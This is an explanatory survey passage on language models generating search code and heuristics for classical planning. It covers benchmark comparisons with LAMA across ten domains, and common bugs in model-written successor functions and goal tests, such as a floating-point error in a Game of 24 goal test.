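One published repair concerns four blocks, with A on B and C on D, where the goal is to swap A and C. The first heuristic gave the starting state an estimate of 4. Lifting A or C raised the estimate to 5, because the heuristic counted the other block as an obstacle only after the lift, so hill climbing would have stopped before its first move. The repaired heuristic counts both obstacles from the start and gives an estimate of 6, so lifting either block lowers it to 5.

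The table compares these methods on 90 test problems from each of ten domains. LAMA is a leading conventional planner. The two studies used different time limits and computers, so small gaps between rows with different limits mean little.

| Method | Minutes allowed | Blocksworld | Transport | Floortile | Sokoban | All 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF heuristic, with search | 5 | 23 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 298 |
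| LAMA | 30 | 61 | 66 | 11 | 40 | 557 |
| Policy | 30 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 563 |
| Policy or search, chosen for each domain | 30 | 90 | 90 | 2 | 34 | 630 |
| Best of 25 heuristics, with search | 5 | 84 | 54 | 30 | 30 | 573 |
| Direct heuristic, hill climbing | 5 | 77 | 68 | 41 | 30 | 623 |

The policies solved every problem in six domains and none in Floortile or Sokoban. They succeed where a fixed routine works, as in Blocksworld. Their plans can be very long, and on several Transport problems they were up to 100 times worse than LAMA's. This was partly because the policies sometimes picked random actions that undid earlier ones. On Sokoban, LAMA did better than every method that used model-written code.

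Pereira and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro for both of their rows, so the difference between 573 and 623 does not come from the choice of model. The feedback seems to matter most. When they sent the model only the problem it had failed to solve and the number of states explored, hill climbing with the resulting heuristics solved 412 problems.

The repair loop needed an average of 3.4 programs per domain instead of 25. Pereira and colleagues also report that evaluating the programs took about 11 minutes per domain instead of 206 hours. But 206 hours is how long 25 programs would take if each used its full five minutes on all 99 training problems, so it looks like an upper limit, and the real saving is probably smaller.

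The check covers only the training problems, but the property nearly always held on the larger ones too. Hill climbing got stuck in only one of 2,700 test runs. The other failed runs, including all those on Sokoban, hit the time limit. Hill climbing explores few states, so the time must have gone into preparing the problem or calculating the estimates. Calculating a direct heuristic for a hard puzzle may require solving much of the puzzle.

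### Why some researchers keep the model in the loop

All of these methods need rules that can be written as code, which many language tasks lack. A successor function can't list every good next paragraph of an essay, and there is no exact test for whether the essay is finished. Sharon points out that the goal in such tasks is often a minimum quality score, and that a model may score the same text differently each time. AutoToS also assumes that the solver has access to the whole state and that each action has one predictable result, which rules out many tasks on live websites.

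Some tasks need both a program's checks and a model's judgment. In a crossword, a program can check whether words fit together, but matching a word to its clue takes knowledge of language. A designer could ask the model to list answers to each clue, then use a depth-first search to fill the grid. The search would find any solution the lists allow, but it would fail if the model left out a right answer. Programming tasks can also combine automatic tests for correctness with a model's rating for style.

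Another objection is that a model that writes a breadth-first search solving 502 Blocksworld problems has shown that it can program, but not that it can plan. Sel, Jia and Jin study planning without outside help partly because external feedback takes careful design and extra computation. Corrêa and colleagues also gave frontier models no tools when testing how well they plan by reasoning alone. Katz and colleagues distinguish studies of a model's abilities from practical planning tools, and direct their criticism of cost and reliability at the tools.

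### Wrong code and oversized searches

A program that contains an error can still solve many problems, so a few successes prove little. Cao and colleagues describe several errors of this kind in code from different models:

| Error | Effect | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| In Blocksworld, the code lets the hand lift a block while already holding one | The first block vanishes | A validator rejects some plans and accepts others |
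| In Sokoban, the code checks a square for walls but not for boxes | Boxes can share a square | A check that all positions differ fails at once |
| In the Game of 24, the code removes every copy of the numbers it uses | 6 + 6 from four sixes leaves only 12 | The new state is too short |
| The goal test accepts [24, 1] | The search stops one move early | The finished plan leaves a number unused |

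With the check on positions switched off, the Sokoban code passed all its unit tests but then solved none of the problems. Passing the tests therefore proves neither soundness nor completeness, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. They validate every plan the search returns.

Validation cannot catch a missing move or a goal test that is too strict. The search either reports that the puzzle has no solution, which leaves no plan to check, or returns a valid plan that is longer than necessary. Thought of Search probably contains an example. All five versions of its Game of 24 code reported one of the 1,362 puzzles as unsolvable, and Katz and colleagues counted this as correct. But of the 1,820 possible sets of four numbers from 1 to 13, exactly 1,362 can make 24, which suggests that every puzzle has a solution.

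The error probably comes from the puzzle 3, 3, 8 and 8. Its only solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which ordinary computer arithmetic evaluates as 23.99999999999999, but the published goal test accepts only exactly 24. Storing the numbers as fractions would fix this. To find such errors, a designer can run the code on problems with known solutions and investigate each case where it finds no solution.

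If the state space is too large, the search instead runs until it exhausts its time or memory and returns nothing. If a smaller version of the puzzle works, the rules are probably right and the search needs a better heuristic or a more compact way of storing states. How the code stores states can greatly affect its speed, even on small problems. In Blocksworld, the fastest of GPT-4's five versions represented a state as a plain set of facts and ran about 17 times faster than the slowest.
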